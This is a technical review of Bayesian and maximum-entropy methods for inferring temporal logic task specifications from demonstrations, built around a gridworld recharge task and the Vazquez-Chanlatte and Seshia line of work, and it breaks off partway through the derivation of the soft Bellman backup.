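# Bayesian and maximum-entropy models for inferring temporal logic tasks from demonstrations

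## Formulas, demonstrations and likelihoods

Inferring a temporal logic task from demonstrations is a problem in robotics and machine learning. Given only a record of a few attempts at a task by a person or a program, a learner tries to recover the rule that the demonstrator meant to satisfy. It states this rule as a formula of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what must happen, what must never happen and in what order. The research grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner recovers a numerical reward function from behaviour, and most of its founding papers appeared between 2017 and 2022.

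Engineers can also get such a formula without demonstrations. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), people write the formula themselves, or describe the task in structured English, a graphical interface or, more recently, ordinary prose that a language model translates. Demonstrations suit people who can do the task more easily than they can state it. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) observe that human apprentices can tell whether somebody has done a job properly long before they can do it themselves, and they want to give robots the same ability.

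To infer a formula from demonstrations, a learner needs a model of how a demonstrator trying to satisfy that formula would behave. Some models follow the principle of maximum entropy and assume nothing about the demonstrator beyond a few stated facts. Others use a hand-designed likelihood, or start from robustness, a signed number that measures how far a signal satisfies or violates a formula.

### A task that needs memory

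*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small task that members of the same group reused in 2019 and 2021. A robot moves north, south, east or west over a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, and never touch a red tile, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile, which is water, it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging.

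The drying rule depends on the past, so an observer can't tell from seeing the robot on a yellow tile whether it has followed the rule. To judge an attempt, the observer has to remember two bits: whether the robot is wet and whether it has ever recharged while wet.

A reward that depends only on the current tile can't do this. Suppose each colour has a fixed reward and a route's score is the sum of its rewards. The route blue, brown, yellow obeys the rule and the route brown, blue, yellow breaks it, but both get the same total because they visit the same colours. Discounting, under which later rewards count for less, breaks the tie, but still no choice of rewards ranks every obedient route above every disobedient one. To see why, let $b$, $n$ and $w$ be the rewards of blue, brown and plain white tiles, and compare routes that take two steps and then reach yellow. For blue-brown to beat brown-blue,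 $b$ must be larger than $n$. For white-white to beat blue-white, $w$ must be larger than $b$. But blue-brown must also beat white-blue, and when $w$ is larger than $b$ this requires $n$ to be larger than $b$, which contradicts the first requirement.

A designer who knows the rule can get around the problem by adding a "wet" flag to the state. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, a learner can't do this because it doesn't yet know the rule, and so doesn't know what to remember. It could remember everything, but with four moves, up to two outcomes per move and ten steps, there can be $8^{10}$ histories, or about a billion. Researchers call this the curse of history.

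### Rewards that stop working

The case for formulas over rewards also extends to tasks that need no memory. In their 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues simplified the task by removing the water and the drying tiles, so that the robot only had to recharge and avoid lava. They then learned a reward from demonstrations with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they deleted one recharge tile in the top left of the grid and kept the same reward, the highest-scoring route ran through lava.

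This is a single constructed example, and they concede that another discount factor would have prevented the accident. But they object that somebody would have to notice the problem and find that factor by hand, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) make the more general point in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* that moving a goal, or slightly changing how the world responds to actions, can change which task a fixed reward encodes.

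Rewards are also hard to combine. If one reward stands for "recharge without touching lava" and another for "don't recharge while wet", their sum may produce very different behaviour depending on the scale of each. Formulas combine by ordinary logic, so an attempt satisfies "A and B" exactly when it satisfies both. The 2017 paper connects this problem with rewards to AI safety, since people are poor at foreseeing when a numerical reward will lead to unintended behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, add that human instructors find reward functions hard to understand and correct, a criticism drawn from work on teaching machines ethical behaviour.

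A formula is either true or false, so it can't express a goal like "run as fast as possible". One can sometimes recast such a goal as "win the race", where any delay risks losing, but not every goal that is a matter of degree has a natural pass-or-fail version.

### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for checking programs and defined it over infinite sequences of states. Demonstrations are finite, so most work on inferring tasks from them uses a version for finite sequences. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) defines this version. The six operators relevant here are listed below for a sequence whose steps run from 0 to $n-1$.

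| Operator | Symbol | True at step $i$ when |
|---|---|---|
| always | $G\,a$ | $a$ holds at every step from $i$ to the end |
| eventually | $F\,a$ | $a$ holds at some step from $i$ to the end |
| until | $a\;U\;c$ | $c$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $a$ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$ |
| historically | $H\,a$ | $a$ holds at every step from 0 to $i$ |
| once | $P\,a$ | $a$ holds at some step from 0 to $i$ |
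| since | $a\;S\;c$ | $c$ holds at some step $j \le i$, and $a$ holds at every step after $j$ up to and including $i$ |

Symbols vary from paper to paper (some write "once" as $O$, and others use boxes and diamonds). Some operators in the table can be defined from others. For example, *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) takes "since" as basic and defines "once $a$" as "true since $a$" and "historically $a$" as "not once not $a$".

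The 2017 paper writes the recharge task in the past-time operators, and one checks the formula at the last step of the attempt:

$$H(\neg \text{red}) \;\wedge\; P(\text{yellow}) \;\wedge\; H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg \text{blue}\;S\;\text{brown})\big)$$

The first two parts mean "never on lava so far" and "recharged at least once". The third means that whenever the robot was on yellow and had been in water before, it had stood on brown since it was last in water. Of the two earlier routes, blue, brown, yellow satisfies the third part because the last brown tile comes after the last blue one. The route brown, blue, yellow violates it because the robot has been in water since it last dried off.

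One can say the same thing looking forward, and check it at the first step:

$$G(\neg \text{red}) \;\wedge\; F(\text{yellow}) \;\wedge\; G\big(\text{blue} \Rightarrow ((\neg \text{yellow}\;U\;\text{brown}) \vee G\,\neg \text{yellow})\big)$$

The final "or always not yellow" is needed because "until" requires its second event to happen. Without this clause, a robot that recharged properly and then stepped in water on its last move would fail for not reaching a brown tile afterwards, even though it no longer had any reason to visit one.

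### Traces, demonstrations and dynamics

A *probabilistic automaton* describes the world in which the demonstrator acts. It is a Markov decision process without the reward, written as a tuple $M = (S, s_0, A, \delta)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $s_0$ is the initial state, $A$ is a finite set of actions, and $\delta(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the 2019 version of the gridworld, the states are the 64 tiles of an eight-by-eight board and the actions are the four moves. Whatever move the robot attempts, it slips and goes left with probability 1/32.

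A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states, and sometimes actions, in one attempt. A *demonstration* is a trace that someone produced while trying to carry out the unknown task, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Most of these models assume a finite horizon, a fixed number of steps $\tau$ after which the attempt ends. With $\tau = 10$, "reach a yellow tile" means "reach one within ten steps", and every attempt has either succeeded or failed by the end.

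Over a fixed horizon, one can identify a formula with the set of traces that satisfy it. That set depends on the environment. If the red lava on a board is moved, different traces satisfy "never touch red", but the formula is the same and still expresses what its author intended. A reward learned on the old board is not guaranteed to express that intent on the new one.

The learner also needs a labelling function, which maps each state to the statements true in it (for example, that a tile is blue). The papers discussed so far take this function as given. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use both the states and the actions in a demonstration, whereas Shah and colleagues use only the states. This difference affects how well a learner can interpret a failure.

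### Bayes' rule and its missing term

Let $X$ be the demonstrations and $\Phi$ the set of candidate formulas. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each formula after taking the demonstrations into account:

$$\Pr(\varphi \mid X, M) = \frac{\Pr(X \mid \varphi, M)\,\Pr(\varphi)}{\sum_{\psi \in \Phi} \Pr(X \mid \psi, M)\,\Pr(\psi)}$$

The prior $\Pr(\varphi)$ is how plausible the formula was before the demonstrations. The likelihood $\Pr(X \mid \varphi, M)$ is the probability of these demonstrations if $\varphi$ is the task. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a learner can ignore it when searching only for the most probable (MAP) formula.

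A temporal logic formula sorts traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, but it does not determine how probable each trace is. Assigning those probabilities requires a model of how often the demonstrator succeeds, which successful routes they prefer, and how they respond when something goes wrong. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that their inference problem is ill-posed as first stated because the likelihood is "left undefined". Shah and colleagues say that the true likelihood depends on the dynamics of the domain and the character of the demonstrators, and that they use a proxy because they know neither.

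Every trace satisfies the empty formula "true", so checking which formulas the demonstrations satisfy is not enough to identify the task. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore measure how much better the demonstrator does than someone acting at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random moves satisfy "eventually yellow" half the time and the full recharge task one time in a hundred. Suppose also that the demonstrator always succeeds, and chooses among successful routes with the same probabilities as a random mover who happened to succeed. Each demonstration that completes the full task is then 50 times more probable under that task than under "eventually yellow", and three such demonstrations are 125,000 times more probable. This is an example of the size principle, which says that among formulas that fit the data, the more restrictive one receives the higher likelihood.

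If wind pushes the robot onto lava in a fourth demonstration, that demonstration has probability zero under the full task, so the likelihood of the whole set is also zero. The calculation assumes that the demonstrator never fails, so this one slip rules out the full task, which the first three demonstrations had favored by 125,000 to 1.

### What a failed attempt can reveal

A different line of work learns formulas from labelled examples. The learner receives traces labelled good or bad and looks for a short formula that accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes the usual way to allow for error, which is to let the formula disagree with a small fraction of the labels. The paper calls these labelled traces "demonstrations", which can confuse a reader moving between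 the two literatures.

In models of a demonstrator, demonstrations are not labeled as successes or failures. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia open with a robot that heads for a yellow tile around some red ones while wind pushes it downwards, and fails. Anyone who sees which moves the robot chose can still guess that it wanted to reach yellow and avoid red, without being told whether the attempt succeeded. Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly distinguish outcomes from expectations by scoring a formula either by "what actually happened" or by what the demonstrator expected to happen, given the action they took.

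The options a demonstrator passes up can also be informative. In the 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot slips into water, goes out of its way to a brown tile, and then heads downwards. The record stops before it reaches a yellow tile. A robot whose only task was to recharge would probably have taken the direct route to yellow, so the detour is evidence for a rule about drying off. A learner that relies on labels can infer little from this attempt, because it is unfinished and nobody has marked it good or bad.

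If the board has no lava on it, no demonstration can show that the task includes avoiding lava. The same paper acknowledges that tasks which lead to nearly the same behaviour are indistinguishable without strong priors or outside information. This problem remains in more recent work. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), which learns temporal constraints by a different method, still describes history-dependent constraints as ill-posed. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) makes the related point that a 2024 Bayesian method for inferring history-dependent rewards from expert behaviour has no guarantee that the data identify the right one.

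### Four kinds of imperfection

Some errors come from the recording rather than the demonstrator, as when a sensor drops out or a tile registers as the wrong colour. Fahim and colleagues treat the true trace as one of several near the recorded one. With two yes-or-no facts per step, two steps and at most one wrong reading, there are five possible traces. The gridworld models assume that the record is exact and account only for imperfections in the demonstrator's behaviour or in the environment.

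*Bad luck* means that the demonstrator chose well but failed by chance. In one of the six demonstrations in the 2019 experiment, the robot steps in water, keeps slipping left, and can't dry off before the ten steps run out. A learner that is given the slip probability and the robot's attempted moves can attribute the failure to chance. If it is given only the tiles the robot visited, it has to guess whether the robot slipped onto them or moved there on purpose.

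*Random mistakes* are poor choices without a pattern, such as pressing the wrong key or briefly losing attention. A model can allow for them by assuming a success rate (the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the formula) or by setting a rationality coefficient. When the coefficient is zero, the modelled demonstrator picks moves uniformly at random, and as it grows, the moves get closer to the best available.

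*Inefficiency* leaves the formula satisfied. The robot wanders before recharging, but it is dry when it recharges and avoids the lava. A learner that only checks satisfaction needs no allowance for this, but one that infers rules from detours can go badly wrong, because a robot that crosses a brown tile for no reason looks much like one obeying a drying rule.

*Systematic error* is the same mistake every time. For example, a demonstrator who doesn't know the rule about drying off after touching water will recharge wet whenever the shortest route crosses a blue tile. Any one of these traces could look like a random mistake. Random mistakes vary, so the intended formula tends to stand out with enough demonstrations. But twenty demonstrations from this person all support the task without the drying rule, and each one raises the probability that a learner assuming random mistakes assigns to the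 wrong formula.

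## A demonstrator who succeeds at a fixed rate

Kasenberg and Scheutz compare the demonstrator with somebody who moves at random, using the *violation cost* of a trace. This is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A robot that clips one lava tile and a robot that stands on lava throughout both violate "never touch lava", but the second has a higher violation cost. A formula's score is the violation cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the same number of random attempts, so lower is better. The empty formula "true" scores zero because no trace can violate it. Kasenberg and Scheutz minimize both this score and the number of symbols in the formula, using a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines formulas and keeps those that no other formula beats on both objectives.

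They compute the demonstrator's cost from either the recorded states or the actions. For the action-based cost, they imagine an agent that, in each situation, picks at random among the actions the demonstrator took there. The choice mattered a great deal in the smaller of their two tests. The task was to always be in a "good" state, which the demonstrator could reach only by an action that works one time in a hundred. In three attempts of ten steps each, the demonstrator chose this action every time and reached the good state once. With the state-based cost, the correct formula survived in only 2 of 20 runs of the search, and most runs settled on "always false", which nothing can satisfy. With the action-based cost, the correct formula survived in all 20.

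The other test had a vacuum-cleaning robot with a battery and a dirty room. The search never returned the demonstrator's formula, because "always eventually clean" was shorter and scored slightly better, at -216.9 against -215.8 on the state-based version. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better anyway. But the method gives no way to convert the gap of 1.1, a difference between counts of deleted steps, into odds. Kasenberg and Scheutz never define a likelihood, so a Bayesian learner has nothing to multiply by the prior. One could exponentiate the score, but the odds would then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia criticise the method for this. It is also slow, with the action-based version averaging a little over nine hours in the 77-state vacuum world.

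Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who presented their 2017 paper at NeurIPS in 2018, name this as the closest earlier work. They describe it as comparing an optimal agent with a random one, though it actually compares the demonstrator's own record with a random agent. They kept the random agent and replaced the count of violations with a probability. To do so, they assumed one thing about the demonstrator, an average rate $p$ of satisfying the formula, called the success rate.

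### The principle of maximum entropy

Many probability distributions over routes are consistent with a demonstrator succeeding 80 percent of the time. The principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the stated facts. The entropy of a distribution $P$, $-\sum P \ln P$, measures how evenly $P$ spreads its probability and is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Choosing a distribution with lower entropy would favour some routes without a fact to justify it.

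Suppose a board allows 100 routes, moves always work as intended, and exactly one route satisfies the formula. For a demonstrator with a success rate of 0.8, the maximum-entropy distribution puts probability 0.8 on the successful route and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among the 99 failing routes, about 0.002 each. If instead 50 routes satisfy the formula and the demonstrator always succeeds, each of those routes gets probability 0.02.

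In this model, trying to do the task changes only how often the demonstrator succeeds. Among successful routes, the demonstrator takes each one with the same relative probability as someone moving at random, and the same is true among failed routes.

When moves can misfire, even a random mover produces some traces more often than others. The model then divides the success rate among successful traces in proportion to how often random moves would produce them, and divides the failure rate among failed traces in the same way. This is equivalent to choosing, from all distributions $P$ with the required success rate, the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the random mover's distribution $R$. The divergence, $\sum P \ln (P/R)$, is zero when $P$ and $R$ are identical and grows as they become more different. If moves always work, minimising it gives the same answer as maximising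 the entropy. If they can misfire, the model is flawed because its demonstrator can in effect choose actions with knowledge of slips that haven't happened yet.

### Deriving the likelihood

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues begin by giving each trace $\xi$ a weight, the product of the probabilities of its state changes:

$$w(\xi) = \prod_{i=0}^{\tau-1} \delta(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})$$

Here $\delta$ is the transition probability and $\tau$ the number of steps. On a board where moves always work, every possible trace has weight 1. Let $\varphi(\xi)$ be 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum-entropy distribution has the form

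$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi, p) = \frac{w(\xi)\, e^{\lambda \varphi(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential multiplies the weight of every successful trace by the same factor $c = e^{\lambda}$ and leaves the failures alone.

The success rate determines $c$. Write $W_\varphi$ for the total weight of the traces that satisfy the formula and $W_{\neg\varphi}$ for the total weight of the rest. Two conditions have to hold:

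$$Z = c\,W_\varphi + W_{\neg\varphi}, \qquad \frac{c\,W_\varphi}{Z} = p$$

Failed traces have total probability $W_{\neg\varphi}/Z = 1-p$, so $1/Z = (1-p)/W_{\neg\varphi}$ and each failed trace $\xi$ has probability $w(\xi)(1-p)/W_{\neg\varphi}$. The second condition gives $c/Z = p/W_\varphi$, so each successful trace has probability $w(\xi)\,p/W_\varphi$.

A random mover gives every sequence of actions the same probability, and so produces $\xi$ with probability $r(\xi) = w(\xi)/(W_\varphi + W_{\neg\varphi})$. The chance rate, which is the probability that random moves satisfy the formula, is $q = W_\varphi/(W_\varphi + W_{\neg\varphi})$. Rewriting the two results in these terms gives the closed form:

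$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi, p) = r(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\[4pt] (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

For a success rate of 0.8 and a chance rate of 0.01, each successful trace is 80 times as probable as it would be under random moves, and each failure about a fifth as probable. With moves that always work, the chance rate is proportional to the number of traces that satisfy the formula, and dividing by it gives the size principle. The doctoral thesis of Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, makes this connection and also solves for $\lambda$:

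$$\lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This $\lambda$ acts as a rationality coefficient, but it favours whole traces instead of single actions. Its value depends on the formula as well as on the person. A demonstrator who succeeds 80 percent of the time has a $\lambda$ of about 6.0 for a formula with a chance rate of 0.01, and about 1.4 for a formula with a chance rate of 0.5. A learner that fixed $\lambda$ for all candidates would therefore assume different success rates for formulas with different chance rates.

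### The score of a set of demonstrations

Suppose the demonstrator gives $n$ independent demonstrations and $k$ of them satisfy the formula. The logarithm of their joint probability is

$$\sum_{\xi \in X} \ln r(\xi) \;+\; k \ln\frac{p}{q} \;+\; (n-k)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The first sum is the same for every formula, so a learner comparing formulas can drop it and keep only $k$, $p$ and $q$. The model needs little computation because the learner never has to simulate a demonstrator who remembers the whole history. It also discards most of each demonstration, since detours, hesitations and attempted moves matter only through whether the trace satisfies the formula.

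The success rate is usually unknown. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, a learner can either assume a value, which is useful with few demonstrations, or estimate it from the data, which is useful with many. The 2018 model uses the estimate $p = k/n$, even though its experiment has only five demonstrations. Substituting this estimate turns the two remaining terms into

$$n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = n\left[\,p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right]$$

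The bracket is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the success rate as its parameter and the other with the chance rate. Since $k/n$ is also the value of $p$ that makes the demonstrations most probable, each formula is compared at the success rate that fits it best.

Here are the scores for five demonstrations and two invented formulas. Random moves satisfy the strict formula 1% of the time and the loose one 50% of the time.

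| Formula | Chance rate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 23.0 |
| Strict | 0.01 | 4 of 5 | 15.9 |
| Loose | 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 3.5 |
| "True" | 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

When all five succeed, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the score is $5 \ln(1/q)$, which is $5 \ln 100 \approx 23.0$ for the strict formula and $5 \ln 2 \approx 3.5$ for the loose one. When one demonstration violates the strict formula, its estimated success rate is 0.8 and its score becomes

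$$5\,\big[\,0.8 \ln 80 + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.99)\,\big] \approx 15.9$$

The failure lowers the strict formula's score by about 7 points but does not rule the formula out. The strict formula still leads the loose one by 12.5 points, so the five demonstrations are about 260,000 times as probable under the strict formula as under the loose one.

Vazquez-Chanlatte relates the score to Sanov's theorem, a result about how improbable an unrepresentative sample is. On this reading, $e^{-\text{score}}$ approximates the probability that a random mover would have matched the demonstrator's record. For five successes out of five at a chance rate of 0.01, the approximation is exact, since $0.01^5 = e^{-23.0}$. For four out of five, it gives 12 in 100 million, while the true probability is about 5 in 100 million. The learner thus looks for the formula under which a random mover would be least likely to match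 the demonstrator's record.

Taken alone, this preference leads to overfitting. Consider a formula that accepts only the five recorded routes. With four possible moves at each of ten steps and no slips, there are 1,048,576 possible routes, so the chance rate is about 5 in a million and the score is about 61, far above that of any sensible task. The thesis warns of this problem and recommends a prior that favours short formulas. The 2018 model instead treats all candidates as equally plausible in advance, apart from one exclusion, so it avoids overfitting only if the list of candidates leaves out formulas like this one.

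### A formula and its negation

The excluded formulas are those that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random mover would. Without this exclusion, the learner couldn't distinguish a task from its negation, because both would have the same score. If a formula has success rate $p$ and chance rate $q$, its negation has success rate $1-p$ and chance rate $1-q$, which only swaps the two terms in the bracket.

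In the worked example, suppose the strict formula is "recharge without touching lava". Its negation is "touch lava or never recharge", which random moves satisfy 99 percent of the time. If four of the five demonstrations recharge safely, only one satisfies the negation, yet the negation also scores 15.9 because the score measures distance from random behaviour in either direction. Satisfying an easy formula only 20 percent of the time is as far from random as satisfying its difficult negation 80 percent of the time. For the negation, $\lambda$ is about -6.0, which corresponds to a demonstrator trying hard to violate it.

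Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by giving probability zero to any formula whose success rate is below its chance rate. The posterior is then

$$\Pr(\varphi \mid X) \;\propto\; \mathbf{1}[\,p \ge q\,] \cdot \exp\!\big(n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the proportionality is approximate. Whenever $p$ and $q$ differ, exactly one of a formula and its negation passes the test. In the example the negation fails it, because 0.2 is less than 0.99.

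They trace the symmetry to estimating the success rate from the data. Assuming a rate in advance removes the exact tie but not the underlying problem. Suppose a learner assumes a success rate of 0.9 for every formula, and all five demonstrations recharge safely. The strict formula scores $5 \ln 90 \approx 22.5$. Its negation, which all five violate, scores $5 \ln(0.1/0.01) \approx 11.5$, while the loose formula, which all five satisfy, scores only $5 \ln 1.8 \approx 2.9$. So a task the demonstrator never performed would rank above one they performed every time. The test excludes the negation here too, because 0.9 is below 0.99.

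Assuming that a demonstrator does at least as well as random moves can eliminate rules that random moves rarely break, because a single violation in a handful of demonstrations can push the observed success rate below chance.

### Searching by implication

To score a formula, the learner needs to know its chance rate and how many demonstrations satisfy it. Counting the demonstrations is easy, but computing a chance rate exactly is #P-complete in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore designed their search to compute as few chance rates as possible.

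The candidate formulas are arranged by implication. "Recharge without touching lava" implies "recharge", because every trace that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second. A random mover is therefore at least as likely to satisfy the second, so a formula's chance rate is never higher than that of any formula it implies.

Suppose one formula implies another and exactly the same demonstrations satisfy both. Their estimated success rates are equal, so their scores can differ only because of their chance rates. For a given success rate, the score falls as the chance rate rises, reaches zero when the two rates are equal, and stays there because of the better-than-random test. The stricter formula's chance rate can't be higher than the looser one's, so it scores at least as well, and the learner doesn't need to compute the looser one's chance rate. The inequality in Lemma 2 of the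 preprint is reversed, so that a higher chance rate gives a score at least as high. This must be a misprint, because the score decreases with the chance rate in the sentence before the lemma, in its proof and in the theorem that relies on it.

Five demonstrations have 32 possible subsets, and for each subset only the strictest formulas that accept exactly those demonstrations can score highest. The search starts from "false", which no trace satisfies, and works up through looser formulas to "true". At each formula it counts the satisfying demonstrations and compares the count with those of the formulas directly below. A looser formula accepts everything that a stricter one does, so if one of them has the same count, it accepts the same demonstrations and the search skips the looser formula. Otherwise the search computes the chance rate and keeps the formula if its score beats the best so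 far.

Suppose four of five demonstrations satisfy "recharge without touching lava" and all five satisfy the looser formula "recharge". Because one more demonstration satisfies the looser formula, the search computes both chance rates. It skips "recharge or dry off", which is looser still, because no additional demonstrations satisfy it.

The saving depends on how many implications between candidates are known. If the candidates form a single chain, each implying the next, five demonstrations require at most six chance rates, one for each possible count from zero to five, however long the chain is. If no candidate implies another, the method is no better than checking every formula. Missing an implication doesn't change the answer, but it makes the search compute some chance rates it could have skipped.

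They first estimated the chance rates by Monte Carlo simulation, running a random mover many times and counting how often it satisfied the formula. This works well for loose formulas but takes too many runs for strict ones. Estimating a chance rate of 0.01 to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10,000 runs, and a chance rate of one in a million takes roughly 100 million. They therefore used simulation only for a coarse estimate and got exact values from a binary decision diagram, a graph for answering a yes-or-no question by testing one bit at a time, with identical branches merged. One diagram encodes the dynamics of the board, the colours of the tiles and the candidate formula together. The chance rate is the number of bit assignments that lead to "yes" divided by the number of all possible assignments. Where the outcomes of a move are not equally likely, extra bits can make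 the counts proportional to the probabilities.

### The gridworld experiment

The experiment uses the recharge task. The robot already has the formula for recharging while avoiding lava, so it has to learn only one of the task's three parts, the drying rule. A human operator gives five demonstrations to convey this rule.

Each candidate uses "and" to join the formula the robot already has to a further formula from a small grammar. The grammar builds statements about the four colours with "not", "and", "implies" and "since", and puts "historically" or "once" in front. After removing trivially false formulas, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had 930 candidates. Some are plausible alternatives and some are strange, such as the rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava. A satisfiability solver determined which candidates imply which. This step can be slow, but its result depends only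 on the colours and the formulas, so it can be reused on a different board.

The search returned exactly the drying rule, the third part of the past-time recharge formula. The printed grammar allows "once" only at the front of a formula, but the recovered rule has "once blue" inside an implication. The printed grammar is presumably incomplete, which makes it harder to check what the 930 candidates were.

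The search took about 95 seconds and computed 172 chance rates, about 18 percent of the 930 that a brute-force search would need. Each took 0.4 seconds on average, so they account for about 69 of the 95 seconds. The paper reports an improvement over brute force of about 5.5-fold, which is close to the ratio of 930 to 172. The gain in running time looks smaller, because computing all 930 chance rates would take a little over six minutes, about four times as long as the search. The 95 seconds also appear to leave out the time spent ordering the candidates, since the algorithm takes the ordering as an input.

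Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that a robot planning with the combined formula must obey all three parts of the task, even on the altered board where the reward-maximising robot went through lava. They do not report testing such a robot.

This experiment is thin evidence for the model. It uses one small gridworld, one hidden rule and one set of five demonstrations, with two thirds of the task supplied in advance. The only comparison is with brute force, which ranks the same candidates by the same score, so it tests the speed of the search but not the quality of the inference. There is no test on the domains that Kasenberg and Scheutz used, or of how often the learner finds the right rule when the demonstrations or the board change.

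The paper also doesn't mention a failed attempt among the five demonstrations. It presents tolerance of errors as an advantage over methods that learn from labelled examples, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later described the 2018 method as robust to unlabelled mistakes. The arithmetic supports these claims, at least for a strict formula that one demonstration in five violates, but the experiment doesn't appear to have tested them.

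## A demonstrator who reacts to chance

A game with one decision shows how the 2018 model goes wrong when actions can fail. Action A always succeeds, and action B succeeds half the time. The harder a demonstrator tries to succeed, the less often they should choose B.

The game has three possible traces. Choosing A gives a successful trace of weight 1, while choosing B gives a successful trace and a failed one, each of weight 1/2. The 2018 model multiplies the weight of every successful trace by the same factor $c$, so it gives B the probability

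$$\Pr(B) = \frac{c/2 + 1/2}{c + c/2 + 1/2} = \frac{c+1}{3c+1}$$

A random player has $c = 1$ and chooses B half the time. As $c$ grows, the probability of choosing B falls towards one third but never goes below it. The factor raises the weight of B's lucky trace as much as that of A's trace, so a demonstrator who badly wants to succeed still chooses B about a third of the time, and in the model B's coin then almost always lands well.

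The error also appears at ordinary success rates. For a rate of 0.9, $c$ is 3 and the model's demonstrator chooses B 40 percent of the time. A real player who did this would succeed only 80 percent of the time. The model's rate reaches 90 percent because its fair coin lands well three times in four.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia try to fix this in a paper posted in 2019 and published in 2020 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. They write that the 2018 model suits only worlds where moves always work, or "open-loop" demonstrators, who fix all their moves in advance and ignore what happens along the way. Even this seems to overstate what the model can handle, since it misjudges B in a game with one decision, where there is nothing to react to. They also write that the model would not predict a robot correcting its course after a slip. It does predict this, because it still gives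 extra weight to moves that lead to success after the slip. Its mistake is to predict too little caution before the slip.

### Causal entropy

The repair comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced the principle of maximum causal entropy in 2010. It changes what a prediction may depend on. Write $S_{1:\tau}$ for the sequence of states and $A_{1:\tau}$ for the sequence of actions. The probability of the actions *causally conditioned* on the states is

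$$\Pr(A_{1:\tau} \,\|\, S_{1:\tau}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \Pr(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1})$$

Each factor contains only the states up to the moment of the action. Ordinary conditioning would put the whole state sequence into every factor, so that the action at step 3 could depend on a slip at step 7. In their conference slides, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia put the idea as "current actions shouldn't depend on information from the future". The causal entropy is the average surprise of the actions under this probability:

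$$H(A_{1:\tau} \,\|\, S_{1:\tau}) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \Pr(A_{1:\tau} \,\|\, S_{1:\tau})\big]$$

The model picks the policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) with the highest causal entropy among those with the required success rate. The 2018 model chose a distribution over whole traces, so it could shift probability towards lucky coin tosses. Here the dynamics stay fixed and the model can adjust only the demonstrator's choices. In the game with A and B, a success rate of 0.9 now requires the demonstrator to choose B 20 percent of the time, because B fails half the time and nothing else fails.

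### The soft Bellman backup

In a longer task, many policies reach the same success rate, and one can find the most random of them by working backwards from the end. Suppose the demonstrator has one decision left, and action $a$ has value $Q(a)$. A policy $\pi$ earns the average value of its actions plus its entropy:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[\,Q(a) - \ln \pi(a)\,\big]$$

This sum is largest when $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, and its maximum is $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. This maximum is the value of reaching the decision, and with it one can repeat the calculation one step earlier.

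Let $\xi_t$ be the history up to step $t$, meaning all the states and actions so far, and let $\varphi(\xi)$ be 1 or 0 as before. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give the demonstrator a reward of $\theta$ for satisfying the formula and nothing otherwise, which leads to these equations:

$$Q_\theta(a, \xi_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(\xi_{t+1}) \mid \xi_t, a\big]$$

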